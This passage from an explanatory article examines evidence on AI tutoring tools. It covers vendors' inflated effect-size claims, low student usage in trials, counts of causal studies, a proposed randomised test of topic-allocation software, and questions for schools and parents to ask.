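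In its advertisement, the company Goblins says the study found growth of about 0.24 SD from two problems a week, more than twice the figure Barshay reports. The two numbers may come from different comparisons within the study, but Goblins doesn't explain the difference there.

Goblins also claims on its site, in *How Goblins Helped DREAM's Lowest Performing Algebra I Students Pass the Regents Exam*, that an effect of 0.20 SD in eight weeks is "about 10 times the typical math tool". The company took the median effect for education programmes of all kinds, 0.10 SD a year, and scaled it down to 0.02 SD for eight weeks. By the same method, an effect of 0.03 SD in one week would also be about ten times the typical tool, although few trials could detect it.

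Half of the students in Arizona reached two problems a week, which is unusually good. But only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software. Laurence Holt, writing in Education Next in 2024, called this the "5 percent problem", in which a company reports excellent results for students who used its product as directed, but only about 5% of students did.

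Suppose a school buys a product for 1,000 students. Fifty use it as directed and score 0.30 SD higher than similar students elsewhere, while the other 950 barely log in and gain nothing. The average effect across the school is 0.015 SD, a twentieth of the advertised 0.30 SD. This assumes the product caused the whole difference for the 50, but they may have scored higher because they are the students who do what their teachers recommend.

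Students don't always use an AI tutor, even when schools set aside lesson time for it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools. Without a human tutor to encourage them, nearly half the children never used it, and the rest averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. According to LA School Report, the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Human tutors raised average use by 1 to 4 minutes a week but didn't improve achievement. In *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), one of the researchers told Chalkbeat, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

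A school deciding whether to buy a tutor should care most about the effect on all the students who receive it, because the school will pay for all of them. A parent who can sit with her child for half an hour a day has more reason to ask about the effect on those who take part. She should still look for an estimate based on random assignment, like the 0.14 SD in Tennessee, rather than a comparison of heavy and light users.

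### How much evidence there is

Studies with strong causal evidence on AI in education have become more common during 2026. Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 20 in its March review and 52 in its November update. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools; the March review had found no studies of this kind. The hub advises education leaders to use the findings as guidance but warns against generalising them to American schools as a whole.

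Susanna Loeb, one of its authors, told LA School Report in September, in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, that no solid research showed AI tutoring could work at scale in the United States, and that researchers' biggest finding was how few students used it. The chief executive of Amira, which sells a reading tutor, disagreed, saying that many independent teams had tested his product and consistently found benefits. Both could be right if the tutor helped students who used it regularly but most students didn't use it regularly.

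Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes a set of studies, including the one of Goblins, that followed about 21,000 students in fourteen states. More results are coming, and Accelerate has promised to publish a summary of every study, whatever the outcome. The companies agreed to take part before they knew the results. This prevents them from publishing only their successes, but it doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment. The studies compare users with similar students who didn't use the product.

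### A trial of the allocation itself

The trials in Tennessee, Maryland and Arizona tested tutoring tools. None tested whether it helps to spend each study hour on the topic where that hour would raise the test score most, and no published trial appears to have done so. An exam-preparation company that ranks topics this way therefore can't use the trials' results, good or bad, as evidence about its ranking.

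The Taipei trial of a Python course comes closest, but its algorithm adjusted the difficulty of problems, not the time given to each topic. The students were also unusual. The Hechinger Report notes that they had all volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen their university applications, and that many had highly educated parents. AEI, an American think tank, adds that students at less selective schools benefited more than those at elite ones, which is a weak sign that more typical students might benefit too.

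A direct test would be simple to design. A company would give all its users the same lessons, questions and explanations, and ask them to study for the same number of hours. For a random half, the software would choose topics by how much an extra hour on each was expected to raise the exam score. For the other half, it would divide the time in proportion to each topic's weight in the exam, a plan anybody can make by hand. Everyone would then take the official exam and an audit test, and repeat the audit test some weeks later.

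| Official exam, compared with the simple plan | Audit test, compared with the simple plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher by a similar amount | The ranking helped students learn more of the subject |
| Higher | No different | The extra points depend on the exam's emphasis or format |
| Higher | Lower | Students gained on exam topics at the expense of the rest |
| No different | No different | The ranking adds little to a plan made by hand |

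The trial would have to be large. In the 20-hour example, the best plan beat an even split between two topics by 1 point. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an effect of 0.07 SD, and detecting it from final scores alone would take about 3,500 students in each group. Few schools could run a trial that size, but a big company could. Riiid's experiment with two score predictors involved more than 67,000 users. The hard part would be getting exam scores from nearly everyone, including those who stopped using the app.

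### Questions to ask before choosing a tutor

A school or parent can ask a company these questions and treat a missing answer as a warning.

- How did similar students do without the product, and who decided which students got it?
- How many students started, and does the result count all of them?
- What did the comparison group do with the same hours?
- Who wrote the test, and how much of it covers what the product teaches?
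- Did students take the test without help, and did anyone test them again weeks later?
- How many minutes a week did the typical student use the product, and what would make our students do the same?
- Which topics got less time as a result, and how did students do on those?
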